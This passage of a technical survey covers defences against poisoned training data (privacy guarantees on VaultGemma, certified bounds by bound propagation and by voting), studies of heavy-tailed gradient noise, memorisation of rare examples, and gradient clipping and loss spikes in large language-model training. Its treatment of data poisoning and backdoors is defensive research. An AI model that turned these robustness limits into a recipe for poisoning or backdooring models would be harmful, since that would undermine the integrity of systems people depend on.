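The guarantee counts each training sequence separately, and one document can produce several. The training pipeline splits long documents and can include the same document up to seven times, although most of the source data sets repeat documents fewer than three times. A poisoned document of 4,096 tokens fills at least four sequences, which already exceeds the budget of three.

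VaultGemma is also less capable than Gemma 3, a non-private Google model of the same size. The table compares the two models and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The first three columns come from Sinha and colleagues and cover school science questions (ARC-Easy), choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) and trivia (TriviaQA). The last two come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which uses FactScore, the share of a text's factual claims that a reference source supports. All figures are percentages.

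| Model | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | TriviaQA | FactScore, AI topics | FactScore, science topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 | 43.2 | 39.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 | 51.9 | 50.4 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 | 27.7 | 39.1 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may be due to VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2 data and training recipe.

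### Enclosing every reachable model

Bound propagation needs no added noise. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) keeps a lower and an upper limit for every parameter during training. These limits form a box that contains all the parameters that any permitted change to the data could produce. The box starts as a single point because the adversary cannot change the initial parameters. Each training step then updates the box.

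1. For each example, compute the lowest and highest value that each entry of its gradient could take anywhere in the current box.
2. Work out the lowest and highest average gradient that the adversary could cause by changing up to k examples in the batch.
3. Move the box's lower limits by the highest possible gradient and its upper limits by the lowest, each multiplied by the learning rate.

If the adversary can replace an example with anything, step 2 has no finite answer, because the new example's gradient could be arbitrarily large. Sosnin and colleagues therefore clamp every entry of each per-example gradient to between −κ and κ. For a batch of n examples, the upper limit on an entry of the average gradient is then

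(sum of the n − k largest upper limits + k·κ)/n.

The upper limit occurs when the adversary removes the k examples with the lowest values and adds k examples with the highest value allowed. The lower limit occurs when the adversary does the reverse.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, initially 0, and a batch has gradients 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. Let κ = 1, k = 1 and the learning rate be 0.1. The clean average is 0.125. Replacing −0.1 with 1 raises it to 0.4, and replacing 0.3 with −1 lowers it to −0.2. Clean training moves the parameter to −0.0125, while the box runs from −0.04 to 0.02. In the next step, even the clean examples have a range of possible gradients, because the parameter could be anywhere in the box.

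Clamping limits each parameter's gradient separately, whereas the clipping used in private training shortens the whole gradient and keeps its direction. Clamping therefore suits a box, but it limits the gradient's total length only weakly. With a million parameters and κ = 0.01, a clamped gradient can still have length 10.

Clipping is optional if the adversary can only make bounded changes, such as shifting each input feature by at most 0.02, because this already limits the possible gradients.

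After training, the final box can certify individual predictions. For a given input, the method computes the lowest score that the predicted class could receive from any model in the box, and the highest score that each other class could receive. If the predicted class's lowest score is above every other class's highest score, no permitted change to the training data can alter the prediction. Unlike the privacy guarantee, this one involves no probabilities, but it applies only to one training run, with a fixed starting point, a fixed data order and settings that the adversary cannot influence.

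### Why the box grows

The box can grow even when training brings models closer together. With the loss ½θ², whose gradient is θ, and a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the distance between two models by 0.9. But the box method subtracts the highest possible gradient from the lowest possible parameter, and the lowest possible gradient from the highest possible parameter. No single model has both values, so the box's width grows by a factor of 1.1 at each step. After 50 steps, two models that started 1 apart are about 0.005 apart, while a box that started 1 wide is about 117 wide.

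The method's limits are also looser than necessary because it picks the worst k examples separately for every parameter, although a real adversary must use the same k examples for all of them. It also allows k changes in every batch, even when the adversary can make only k changes in the whole data set. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller et al., 2024), which introduced the method, notes that the limits also tend to weaken exponentially with a network's depth. Useful certificates often need larger batches or fewer passes through the data than normal training.

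The 2025 paper measures how loose the box method's limits are on a problem much smaller than practical networks, where the exact limits can be computed. The model had 10 parameters and was trained for 14 steps on 128 points in two classes, and the adversary could flip one label. The widths of the box method's final limits added up to 339.7. An exact optimisation over the whole training run reduced the total to 15.3, but took 54 minutes instead of about two seconds. Sosnin and colleagues then retrained the model with every possible label flip and found that each exact limit was reached by at least one flip, so the box method had overstated the adversary's reach by a factor of about 22.

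### Certified results so far

The larger experiments first appeared in the 2024 paper, and the 2025 paper repeats them. They use short training runs on small models or on the last layers of somewhat larger ones.

| Task | What was trained | Passes through the data | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use, about 2 million records | A network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons | 1 | 10,000 in the main test |
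| Handwritten digits (MNIST), 60,000 images | A linear classifier on 32 features | 3 | 60,000 |
| Retinal scans, about 97,000 images | The last dense layer of a small image network | 2 | 6,000 |
| Steering angles, about 32,000 video frames | The dense layers of PilotNet, a driving network | 2 | 10,000 |

On the electricity data, the method gave informative limits on the prediction error even when the adversary could slightly alter all 10,000 examples in a batch. The limits were looser for wider and deeper networks and for higher learning rates, and tighter for larger batches.

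The network for retinal scans was first trained on scans without drusen, a type of deposit in the eye. Fine-tuning it on batches in which half the scans showed drusen raised its accuracy on this class from about 50% to over 80%. The certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until about 600 scans per batch, or 20% of the drusen scans, could be mislabelled. If the adversary could instead alter the images by only slightly more than 0.02 per feature, the certificate lost this advantage at about 500 scans. The limits were weaker still when the adversary could freely replace both images and labels.

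The steering experiment allowed only small changes to the labels. Fine-tuning reduced the error on video with difficult lighting, but the certified limit on the error worsened as more labels could change.

Both papers say that raising κ can increase certified accuracy on the retinal scans while reducing ordinary accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the formula for replaced examples, in which a higher κ gives the adversary more influence. The papers may be referring to stronger clipping, which corresponds to a lower κ.

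### Voting among separately trained models

Levine and Feizi published a the method in 2020 that certifies predictions by voting, without tracking gradients. A fixed rule divides the training data into separate parts, a model is trained on each part, and the models vote on every prediction. An added example enters only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 1,800 of 3,000 models choose one class and 700 choose the runner-up, 549 poisoned examples cannot change the winner, because each can narrow the lead of 1,100 by at most two. The argument works for any type of model and any number of training steps, but each model learns from little data. With 3,000 models, each gets the labels of only 20 of the 60,000 MNIST images. In a comparison by Sosnin and colleagues, voting gave stronger certificates against flipped labels than the box method in every test, but training the 3,000 models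 took about 20 hours, compared with a few seconds for the box method.

### When a certificate runs out

A certificate is called vacuous when it permits every outcome and so guarantees nothing, for example when its limit on a probability is above 1 or its box is so large that it contains models making any prediction. A vacuous certificate does not prove that an attack exists. Showing that a model is vulnerable requires finding poisoned data that changes its behaviour.

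In 2024, Sosnin and colleagues compared their limits with a few simple attacks. On the electricity data, they altered up to 2,000 examples per batch to push chosen parameters in chosen directions. The poisoned runs stayed close to the clean one, and the box was much larger than the region they covered. On the retinal scans, randomly mislabelling drusen scans as healthy reduced accuracy significantly, though it stayed within the certified range. That model was clearly vulnerable, but the worst possible damage remained uncertain.

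Privacy guarantees can also be loose because they have to cover every possible set S of trained models, including sets of models that behave normally but whose parameters contain a faint trace of the sequences added to the training data. Leaving such a trace is much easier than planting a backdoor. For example, four added sequences can change VaultGemma's average clipped gradient by at most 4C/517,989, or about 0.000008C, in any one step, yet the guarantee permits almost any change in the probability of an outcome. Only tests against real attacks can therefore show how much protection private training gives beyond what its guarantee proves.

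## How gradients measured in training differ from a stationary signal

The guarantees for adaptive filters and clipped descent depend on the noise in the data, unlike the privacy guarantee. Gradients recorded from many networks show that some assumptions of the stationary signal model fit training better than others.

| | Stationary signal | Neural-network training |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Fixed | The true gradient changes length and direction as the model learns |
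| Tails | Occasional bursts on top of ordinary noise | Disputed, and dependent on what one measures |
| Noise scale | Constant | Changes during training |
| Symmetry | Symmetric noise, or inputs that average zero | Very skewed for rare words |
| Dependence over time | None | Each example usually returns once per epoch |
| Outliers | Faulty readings | Errors, or rare but correct examples |
| Clean majority | Pulls the estimate back in every direction | Exerts no pull in some directions |

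### What counts as a heavy tail

Gradient noise is the difference between a batch gradient and the gradient over the whole training set. A clean way to measure it is to freeze the parameters, compute the full gradient once and compare many batch gradients with it. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses this method at several points while a language model is being fine-tuned, with batches of four examples. The measurements form a large grid, with a row for each parameter and a column for each batch, and different ways of analyzing it can lead to opposite conclusions about the noise.

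Suppose a network has a million parameters and the noise in each is normally distributed from batch to batch, with a standard deviation of 100 for 1% of the parameters and 1 for the rest. Within a single batch, the noise values across all parameters look heavy-tailed, because most are around 1 in size and a few are around 100. But if the noise is independent across parameters, the length of the whole noise vector is about 10,050 for nearly every batch, varying by roughly 1%. Batch clipping acts on the length of the gradient, so no batch would stand out as an outlier here.

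Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, trained fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. At regular intervals, they pooled the gradient noise from all parameters and batches and fitted a symmetric α-stable distribution to it. The tail index α is 2 for a normal distribution, and any lower value means infinite variance. The estimates of α were 1.1 to 1.2 for the fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 to 1.1 for AlexNet, once it was wide enough to perform reasonably well. Batch size had little effect on the estimates.

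Their estimator compares the typical size of one entry with that of a sum of K entries. For α-stable noise, the sum is typically K^(1/α) times as large. The estimator assumes that all parameters have the same noise scale. In the million-parameter example, with sums of 10,000 entries and the noisier parameters spread evenly through the list, it would give an α of about 1.34, although every parameter's noise is normal. A larger batch would shrink all the entries by the same factor and leave this estimate unchanged. True α-stable noise would also keep the same α, so the result on batch size is consistent with both α-stable noise and normal noise whose scale varies between parameters.

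Zhang and colleagues instead measured the length of the noise vector, with the parameters frozen at their initial values. They compared ResNet50, an image classifier, on ImageNet photographs with BERT, an early language model, on Wikipedia and books. The lengths clustered around their mean for ResNet50 but had a long tail for BERT. BERT's estimated variance had not settled when the sample size approached ten million. When they measured an example from Şimşekli and colleagues in the same way, its noise was well concentrated.

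Both the architecture and the data contribute to BERT's heavy-tailed gradient noise. Zhang and colleagues varied the two separately. With attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another, the noise was heavy-tailed on both real text and artificial, normally distributed inputs, while without these layers it was heavy-tailed only on text.

A variance estimate can fail to settle even when the true variance is finite. One example is lognormal noise, whose logarithm is normal, with a median size of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 on the log scale. Its average squared size is 2,981, but an estimate of this average from ten million draws has a standard error of about 2,800. This noise satisfies the finite-variance assumption, p = 2, yet about one draw in 1,000 is more than 480 times the median.

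### The tests of 2022 and 2024

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, applied statistical tests to both readings of the grid. They froze LeNet, a small image network, and recorded its gradients for 5,000 batches of 100 examples each. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with random initial parameters.

| Set of values tested | Compatible with a power law | Compatible with a normal distribution |
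|---|---|---|
| All parameters in one batch | 81.8% of batches | 0.3% of batches |
| One parameter over all batches | 0% of parameters | 66.8% of parameters |

Xie and colleagues conclude that the earlier evidence for heavy tails describes differences between parameters, and that the noise caused by drawing batches is mostly close to normal. The second claim is weaker than the first. If the noise were exactly normal, about 95% of the parameters would pass a test at their 5% significance level. Only 66.8% passed here and 56.6% in a trained LeNet, and the share stayed well below 95% even with batches of 1,000. For many parameters, the noise follows neither a power law nor a normal distribution. The study did not include large language models, where Zhang and colleagues had found the heavy tails.

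The differences between parameters also affect filtering by direction. Xie and colleagues found that the variance along the kth noisiest direction falls roughly as k^(−s), with s between 0.86 and 1.43. At s = 1.3, the hundredth direction has about 1/400 of the variance of the first. This unevenness weakens SEVER's guarantee. The pattern was similar when 40% or 80% of the labels were wrong and when all of them were random, so it can't be used to tell whether the labels are correct.

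*Revisiting the Noise Model of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Battash, Wolf and Lindenbaum, 2024) revives the α-stable model but gives each parameter its own α. Battash and colleagues fitted normal and α-stable curves to the noise of about 10,000 parameters per network. The α-stable curve fit better for over 99% of the parameters in image classifiers, about 97% in CLIP, which matches images with captions, and 88% to 97% in image generators.

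These percentages overstate the evidence, because the normal curve is the special case α = 2 of the α-stable family, so the more flexible curve should rarely fit worse. The size of the improvement is more informative. For one image classifier with batches of 32, the fitting error was 0.0180 with the normal curve and 0.0009 with the α-stable one, which is strong evidence against normal noise. For the smaller CLIP model with batches of 256, the errors were 0.0040 and 0.0036, respectively. Neither result shows that the variance is infinite, because Battash and colleagues' tables compare only these two curves, and another distribution with finite variance might fit better than both.

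*Emergence of heavy tails in homogenized stochastic gradient descent* (2024) suggests that this is possible, although it studied the parameters during training, not the gradient noise. A third curve, Student's t-distribution, whose tails can be heavy or light, fitted the recorded parameters very well, while the α-stable curve greatly overestimated their tails.

Batch size is another reason studies disagree. Suppose that one example in 1,000 has an extreme gradient. About 90% of batches of 100 contain no such example, so the few batches that do are outliers. A batch of 10,000 contains about ten, give or take three, so the gradients of batches that size look almost normally distributed. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* similarly attributes departures from the normal shape to batches too small for averaging to have taken full effect. But large batches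 contain, on average, the same share of extreme examples as small ones, so near-normal batch noise is not evidence that per-example clipping would have no effect.

More recent work has not settled the question, which Tong and colleagues describe as still under debate. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports heavy-tailed noise in nanoGPT, a small language model trained on web text. It estimates the tail index with the methods of Şimşekli and colleagues, so its estimate may again depend on how much the parameters differ in scale. Zhang and colleagues found extreme batch gradients in a language model but not in an image classifier, whereas Şimşekli and colleagues and Battash and colleagues report heavy tails in image classifiers too. None of these measurements establishes that the variance is infinite.

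### Heavy tails from ordinary data

Heavy tails can also arise when neither the inputs nor the labels contain extreme values. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) illustrates this with a model that has a single weight w and predicts y as w·x. The values x and y are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so the best weight is 0. With a learning rate of ½, each step is

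w ← (1 − ½x²)·w + ½x·y.

Most steps shrink |w|. But if x is above 2 or below −2, which happens in about 4.6% of steps, the factor in brackets is below −1 and |w| grows. Two draws of x = 3 in a row multiply w by about 12. Occasional sequences of such draws produce sharp spikes, and in the long run the probability that |w| exceeds u falls only as about u^(−2.9).

*The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD* (Gürbüzbalaban et al., 2020) analyses the same phenomenon more generally. The learning rate strongly affects how often w grows. At a learning rate of 0.1, w grows only when |x| exceeds about 4.5, which happens roughly once in 130,000 steps. If the measured gradients are heavy-tailed, it may therefore be better to take smaller steps rather than remove data.

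This example also shows that the shape of a tail is hard to identify. The theory predicts a power law, but even with ten million simulation steps, a standard test could not rule out a lognormal tail.

### A target and a scale that move

The right estimate of a stationary signal stays the same over time, but in training the true gradient changes even if the data don't. For example, if a loss has gradient (θ₁, 0.01·θ₂) and training starts at θ = (1, 10), the first gradient is (1, 0.1). After 50 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, the gradient is about (0.005, 0.095). Its length has fallen to less than a tenth of its initial value, and its direction has turned by about 81 degrees. Past gradients therefore make outliers easier to recognise only over periods in which the true gradient changes little.

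The effect of a fixed clipping threshold also changes during training, because the gradients of clean examples shrink while the threshold stays the same. For a classifier with two classes and inputs of length 1, the length of an example's gradient is 1 − q, where q is the probability that the model gives to the example's label. At the start, q is about 0.5 for every example, so a threshold of C = 0.4 shrinks all the gradients from about 0.5 to 0.4 and every example has equal influence. Later, a typical example might have q = 0.95 and a gradient of 0.05, which passes unchanged, while a mislabeled example with q = 0.1 has a gradient of 0.9, which shrinks to 0.4. The mislabeled example then has eight times the influence of a typical example, and 400 times once typical examples reach q = 0.999.

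How much the noise drifts during training depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues measured it at the start of successive epochs and found that it hardly changed for ResNet50, but for BERT it changed drastically in scale and became more concentrated. Şimşekli and colleagues usually saw two phases. In a nine-layer network, their tail index fell quickly during the first 1,000 steps, accuracy dropped suddenly when the index was lowest, and the index then settled. In the nanoGPT measurements, the noise grew in proportion to the gradient, both for single parameters and for whole weight matrices. The theory in *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Zhang and Lin, 2026) allows for this, as does the theory of Nekrasova and colleagues.

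One response is to let the clipping threshold follow the scale of the gradients. Zhang and colleagues gave each parameter its own threshold, equal to a running average of the size of its recent gradients. They first tested the method's components on Transformer-XL, a small language model. Clipping the whole gradient improved SGD, but SGD still performed much worse than Adam. Clipping each parameter's gradient separately made SGD comparable to Adam, and letting the thresholds follow the gradients made it faster. A 12-layer BERT trained with the complete method predicted 67.2% of hidden words correctly, compared with 66.4% when trained with Adam.

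But outliers also shift a threshold that adapts to the data. In the BERT experiments, each new gradient had a weight of 1% in the running average. One gradient 1,000 times the usual size would raise the threshold about elevenfold, and after 100 ordinary steps the threshold would still be more than four times its original level. The adaptive filters described earlier avoided this problem by estimating the noise scale from a median.

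### Rare words

*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner et al., 2024) offers another explanation for the gap between Adam and SGD with whole-gradient clipping, based on word frequencies rather than noise. A few words are very common, but the many rare words together make up a large part of any text. Plain gradient descent moves the parameters specific to a word roughly in proportion to the word's frequency, so it learns a word that is 10,000 times rarer about 10,000 times more slowly. Adam divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, which removes most of this difference.

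Kunstner and colleagues grouped words by frequency and tracked the loss for each group. With plain gradient descent, the loss fell quickly for common words but only slightly for rare ones, while with Adam it fell at similar rates across groups. The same pattern appeared in image classifiers with similarly imbalanced classes, in linear models, and in training without sampling noise, so clipping outliers cannot fully solve the problem.

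Heavy tails in the data still affect the choice of optimiser. *On Surprising Effectiveness of Masking Updates in Adaptive Optimizers* (2026) compares Adam with Magma, which masks some updates. The two methods performed similarly on normally distributed inputs, but Magma was much better on heavy-tailed ones.

Rare words also make gradients very skewed. Suppose that a word makes up one in 10,000 words of a text and that the model gives it exactly this probability. The gradient for the word's score is −0.9999 when the word appears and +0.0001 otherwise, so the average is zero. If this entry is clipped at 0.01 for each example, the rare large values shrink to −0.01, the small ones stay the same, and the average becomes positive. Training then lowers the word's probability to about one in a million, where the clipped gradients average zero. Clipping alone has made the model underestimate the word's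 frequency by a factor of 100. Clipping the average gradient over a batch of 100,000 words at 0.01 would usually change nothing, because such a batch contains the word about ten times.

### Examples that return

The theorems for clipped training assume independent draws, but most trainers shuffle the data and use every example once per epoch. *Anti-Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2023) points out that this makes the noise at different steps dependent. Suppose 500 examples have a gradient of +1 and 500 have −1, whatever the parameters. The gradients add up to zero over one shuffled epoch, whereas the sum of 1,000 independent draws would typically be about 32 away from zero. Ordinary noise therefore cancels more completely than it would with independent sampling.

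This cancellation helps only when examples pull in opposite directions. An unusual example also returns in every epoch, so its contribution accumulates if no other example opposes it.

### Rare but correct examples

An absurd thermometer reading can be ignored without losing any information about the temperature. A training example that fits badly, however, may be the only one of its kind. Feldman (2020), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a model has to fit such examples to reach the best possible accuracy, even if it cannot distinguish them from errors.

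For example, suppose a training set has 50,000 images, and 20% of all images belong to 10,000 rare kinds, each making up one image in 50,000. About 37% of these kinds appear exactly once in the training set. If the model can recognise a kind from one example but gets it wrong without any, refusing to fit isolated examples lowers accuracy on new images by 37% of 20%, or about 7.4 percentage points.

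The argument depends on how rare the rare kinds are. If the same 20% were divided among a million kinds, each a hundred times rarer, almost none would appear in the training set, and fitting the ones that did would gain only about 0.2 percentage points. Feldman's argument relies on evidence that natural data often have a long tail, with many kinds that are just common enough to be seen once or twice.

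In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the argument. They defined an example's memorisation score as the probability that a model labels it correctly when it is in the training set, minus the probability when it is not. To estimate the scores, they trained thousands of networks on random subsets of the data. Removing examples with high scores from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet reduced test accuracy more than removing the same number of random examples. They also found many test images that the networks classified correctly much more often when one particular training image, usually a similar-looking one, was present.

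The comparison with random removal makes this good evidence that some memorised examples are useful. It does not show that all of them are, and the high-scoring examples also included ambiguous and wrongly labelled images. CIFAR-100's test set contains near-copies of some training images, which probably exaggerates the benefit on that dataset.

A strict limit on the influence of one example also limits what a model can learn from a rare example. Suppose a model trained without a certain rare image labels it correctly with probability 0.01. Under differential privacy with ε_DP = 2 and a negligible δ, adding the image to the training set can raise this probability to at most 0.074. The same bound applies to a planted example, because the guarantee covers any single example.

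### When no clean example pushes back

In the five-reading example, Huber's estimate moved by only 0.125 because all five readings determined the same number, so the good readings limited the bad one's effect. But a model with many parameters can fit a wrong example by changing parameters that do not affect its predictions on the clean examples.

Suppose a linear model predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂. Nine clean examples have x = (1, 0) and y = 1. A tenth has x = (1, 1) and is mislabeled as y = −1 instead of 1. The parameters θ = (1, −2) fit all ten labels exactly.

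Suppose training starts at θ = (1, 0) and uses all ten examples at every step, with a learning rate of 1 and each example's gradient clipped at 0.1. The wrong example pushes each parameter down by about 0.007 per step. The clean examples' gradients counteract this push in θ₁, which never falls below about 0.99. But the clean inputs have x₂ = 0, so their gradients for θ₂ are always zero and cannot counteract the push there. After about 270 steps, θ₂ is close to −1.9 and the model predicts nearly −1 for the wrong example. With a threshold of 0.01, this takes about ten times as long. The clean loss does not change with θ₂, so the displacement bound for clipped training does not limit how far θ₂ can move.

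Clipping does limit the damage in a short run. In 30 steps, θ₂ can move by only 0.21. Large networks have many directions like θ₂, and as Xie and colleagues note, they can fit even random labels, though more slowly than correct ones. Correct examples of a common kind have similar gradients that add up, whereas an isolated wrong example is fitted only through its own gradient, applied repeatedly.

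Weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls every parameter towards zero, can partly counteract the tenth example's effect on θ₂. Suppose it adds 0.01 times each parameter's value to the gradient. Without clipping, θ₂ settles at about −1.8, and the prediction for x = (1, 1) is −0.8. With clipping at 0.1, θ₂ settles at about −0.7 and the prediction is +0.27, which has the right sign. But if the tenth example were a rare case whose correct label was −1, clipping and weight decay together would make the model get it wrong.

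## Clipping and loss spikes in large language-model training runs

Clipping each example separately, as in the example with θ₂, slows the fitting of a wrong label. Developers of large language models usually clip the gradient of a whole batch instead, to keep training stable. *AdaGC* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this a standard strategy. None of the reports discussed below on large non-private runs mentions per-example clipping. VaultGemma was trained with it to guarantee privacy, and Nobile and Grohs tried clipping small groups of sequences, but only on a small GPT-2 model.

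### Published thresholds

A common threshold is 1.0, but its effect varies widely between runs. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes training a small language model on about 400 billion tokens. Once training had settled, clipping changed the gradient on only 0.16% of steps. The run also skipped five steps each time the norm exceeded 5, which happened twice. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) reports on 32 runs of tiny bilingual models in which 98.7% to 99.99% of batch gradients had a norm above 1, so clipping was almost always active.

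The reports on much larger models give less detail about gradient clipping. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, and *Kimi K2* (2025) describes one with about a trillion. Both teams used Muon, an optimiser that keeps a running sum of past gradients for each weight matrix and evens out the sum's strength across directions. The gradient's length therefore hardly affects the update's size, but an outlier can still dominate the sum and determine the update's direction. DeepSeek's list of training settings includes no gradient-clipping threshold, and the Kimi team's published optimiser limits attention weights, not gradients. Either team may still have clipped gradients.

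In reinforcement learning, "clipping" often applies to the ratio between the probabilities that the new and old versions of a model give to the same output, as in GRPO, which DeepSeek also used. Clipping this ratio removes the incentive to push it outside a set range, but does not limit the norm of the gradient.

### What a loss spike is

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the training loss. *K2-V2* (2025) counts a spike when the loss is more than five typical fluctuations above its recent level. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes spikes of very different severity in the training of a 375-billion-parameter model. In one, the loss reached 1.07 instead of the usual 0.89 for a single step, and training continued unaffected. In another, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and training restarted from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the optimiser's state.

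*Every FLOP Counts* (2025) distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can reduce benchmark results to near chance. In *ZClip*, Kumar, Owen and colleagues (2025) cite a 65-billion-parameter model whose developers needed 30 extra days to deal with spikes.

The loss can spike even without a bad training example. For the loss ½hθ², each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηh. If h = 3 and η = 1, the factor is −2, so θ overshoots the minimum and lands twice as far away on the other side. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a two-parameter model in which such overshooting raises the loss tenfold within two steps, after which the parameters settle where the loss curves less. Whether spikes in large runs arise this way is an open question. Wang, Li and colleagues list bad data, hardware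 faults, low numerical precision and optimiser settings among the known triggers.

### How clipping interacts with Adam

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g and v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g².

Adam moves each parameter by −η·m/√v, apart from small corrections, where η is the learning rate and m and v are running averages of the gradient and its square. Halving every gradient halves both m and √v, so the step stays the same. Clipping that shrinks all gradients by a similar factor therefore changes little. *Does the Mixer Matter?* makes this point about its own runs, where the median gradient norms were between 2.6 and 3.6.

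A single outlier does not cancel out in this way. If a parameter's gradient is always 1 except for a single value of 100, with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the update at the outlier is about 3.3 times its usual size. The outlier's effect on m fades faster than its effect on v, so updates become smaller than usual after about 14 steps and are still less than half their usual size 1,000 steps later. If clipping first reduces the outlier to 2, the update is only 10% larger than usual and v hardly changes. *SPAM* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in a simulation with random gradients, where m took about 50 steps to recover from a spike and v was still too high after 200.

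Adam already limits how much an outlier gradient can lengthen a single step. In this example, even a gradient of a million would make the step only about 3.2 times as long as usual. With β₂ = 0.95, the value DeepSeek used for the parameters it trained with AdamW (Adam with weight decay), the outlier of 100 would make the step about half as long as usual. The choice of β₂ thus affects robustness as much as a clipping threshold might.

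Adam can also cause spikes when gradients are small. If they shrink quickly, v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, lags behind but keeps falling, so a gradient of the same size produces a longer and longer step. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) tracked this in a language model with about 10 million parameters. Before each of seven spikes, v for certain layers fell by about 0.1% per step, the fastest rate that β₂ = 0.999 allows, because new gradients were adding almost nothing to it. Lowering β₂ reduced the spikes. Clipping can't prevent this build-up because the gradients aren't large enough to clip until the spike begins.

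### The same batch at another checkpoint

Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from 2022, had about 20 loss spikes despite gradient clipping. Its developers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike, according to *COPUS* (2026), and skipped several hundred batches, according to Kumar and colleagues. Replaying batches that had triggered a spike did not consistently reproduce it. The developers concluded that spikes probably came from rare combinations of particular batches with a particular training state.

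An example can therefore be an outlier for one state of a model and ordinary for another. Suppose a linear model predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and an example has x = (0, 10) and y = 0. Its gradient is zero when θ₂ = 0 but has length 100 when θ₂ = 1. An example with x = (1, 0) has the same gradient in both cases. A faulty thermometer reading, by contrast, is wrong regardless of what the observer believes about the temperature.

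Later runs mostly support this view. *Every FLOP Counts* describes skipping the update when a spike occurs and feeding the same data in again at a random later time, which makes sense only if most of that data is harmless by then. Wang, Li and colleagues avoided one spike by resuming the run, even though the data and random seed were the same. The only difference was tiny random variation in how the attention software computes gradients.

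Restarting from a checkpoint does not always help. In the *K2-Horizon* run, the monitoring software resumed from one checkpoint more than forty times as spikes recurred, and training got past that stretch only after it resumed from a checkpoint 500 steps earlier. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) tested batch skipping on a 162-million-parameter model. Whenever a batch's loss was more than seven standard deviations from the recent average, the software skipped the batch and restored an earlier optimiser state. This only delayed the spikes, which suggests that the cause was in the model's parameters and the optimiser's state. DeepSeek also found that spikes came back after rollbacks.

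Some data make loss spikes more likely. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes removing text with repeated word sequences to reduce spikes when training OLMo 2, an openly documented language model. Still, one spike is weak evidence for permanently deleting a batch, because most of its examples may be correct and useful later.

### Thresholds that follow the gradients

Because a fixed threshold becomes less strict as gradients shrink, Kumar and colleagues designed one that follows them. Their method, ZClip, keeps running estimates of the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the batch gradient's norm. At each step it computes z = (‖g‖ − μ)/σ. If z is above 2.5, it shortens the gradient to

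μ + (2.5²/z)·σ,

so more extreme gradients end up closer to the mean. With μ = 0.2 and σ = 0.05, a norm of 0.9, which a fixed threshold of 1.0 would let through, has z = 14 and shrinks to about 0.22. ZClip then updates μ and σ with the shortened norm, which keeps the outlier from raising the threshold much.

Kumar and colleagues trained a language model with a billion parameters on 50 billion tokens at a learning rate of 0.001. AutoClip, an older method, sets the clipping threshold at a percentile of all past gradient norms.

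| Method | Loss spikes | Test loss | HellaSwag (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 12 | 2.90 | 31.0 |
| Fixed threshold of 1.0 | 6 | 2.33 | 43.0 |
| AutoClip | 0 | 2.20 | 48.1 |
| ZClip | 0 | 2.18 | 49.3 |

The gap in training loss between the fixed threshold and ZClip was much smaller at a learning rate of 0.0005, the best one for the fixed threshold (2.27 versus 2.24). ZClip's main benefit was making higher learning rates usable. At 0.003, training with the fixed threshold failed, while ZClip matched the fixed threshold's best loss with 18.6 billion fewer tokens. At 0.005, both failed. All these runs used β₂ = 0.999, so a lower β₂ might have prevented some of the spikes without ZClip.

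ZClip still has one threshold for the whole model. If the gradient of a single tensor (a matrix or vector of weights) becomes very large, clipping shrinks the gradients of all the other tensors too. AdaGC gives each tensor its own limit. After 100 steps of ordinary clipping, it scales down any tensor's gradient whose norm is more than 4% above a running average of that tensor's past gradient norms. Each new norm, measured after clipping, has a weight of 1% in the average, so the average can grow by at most 0.04% per step. An outlier hardly affects it, but if the true gradient norm doubles permanently, the limit needs at least 1,700 steps to double too.

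In a test on a 1.7-billion-parameter model over 19,000 steps, Wang, Li and colleagues counted 54 spikes with a fixed global threshold, 8 with ZClip and 1 with AdaGC. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 48.4% with both the fixed threshold and ZClip, and 50.4% with AdaGC. Removing most of the spikes did not improve accuracy by itself, since ZClip did no better than the fixed threshold.

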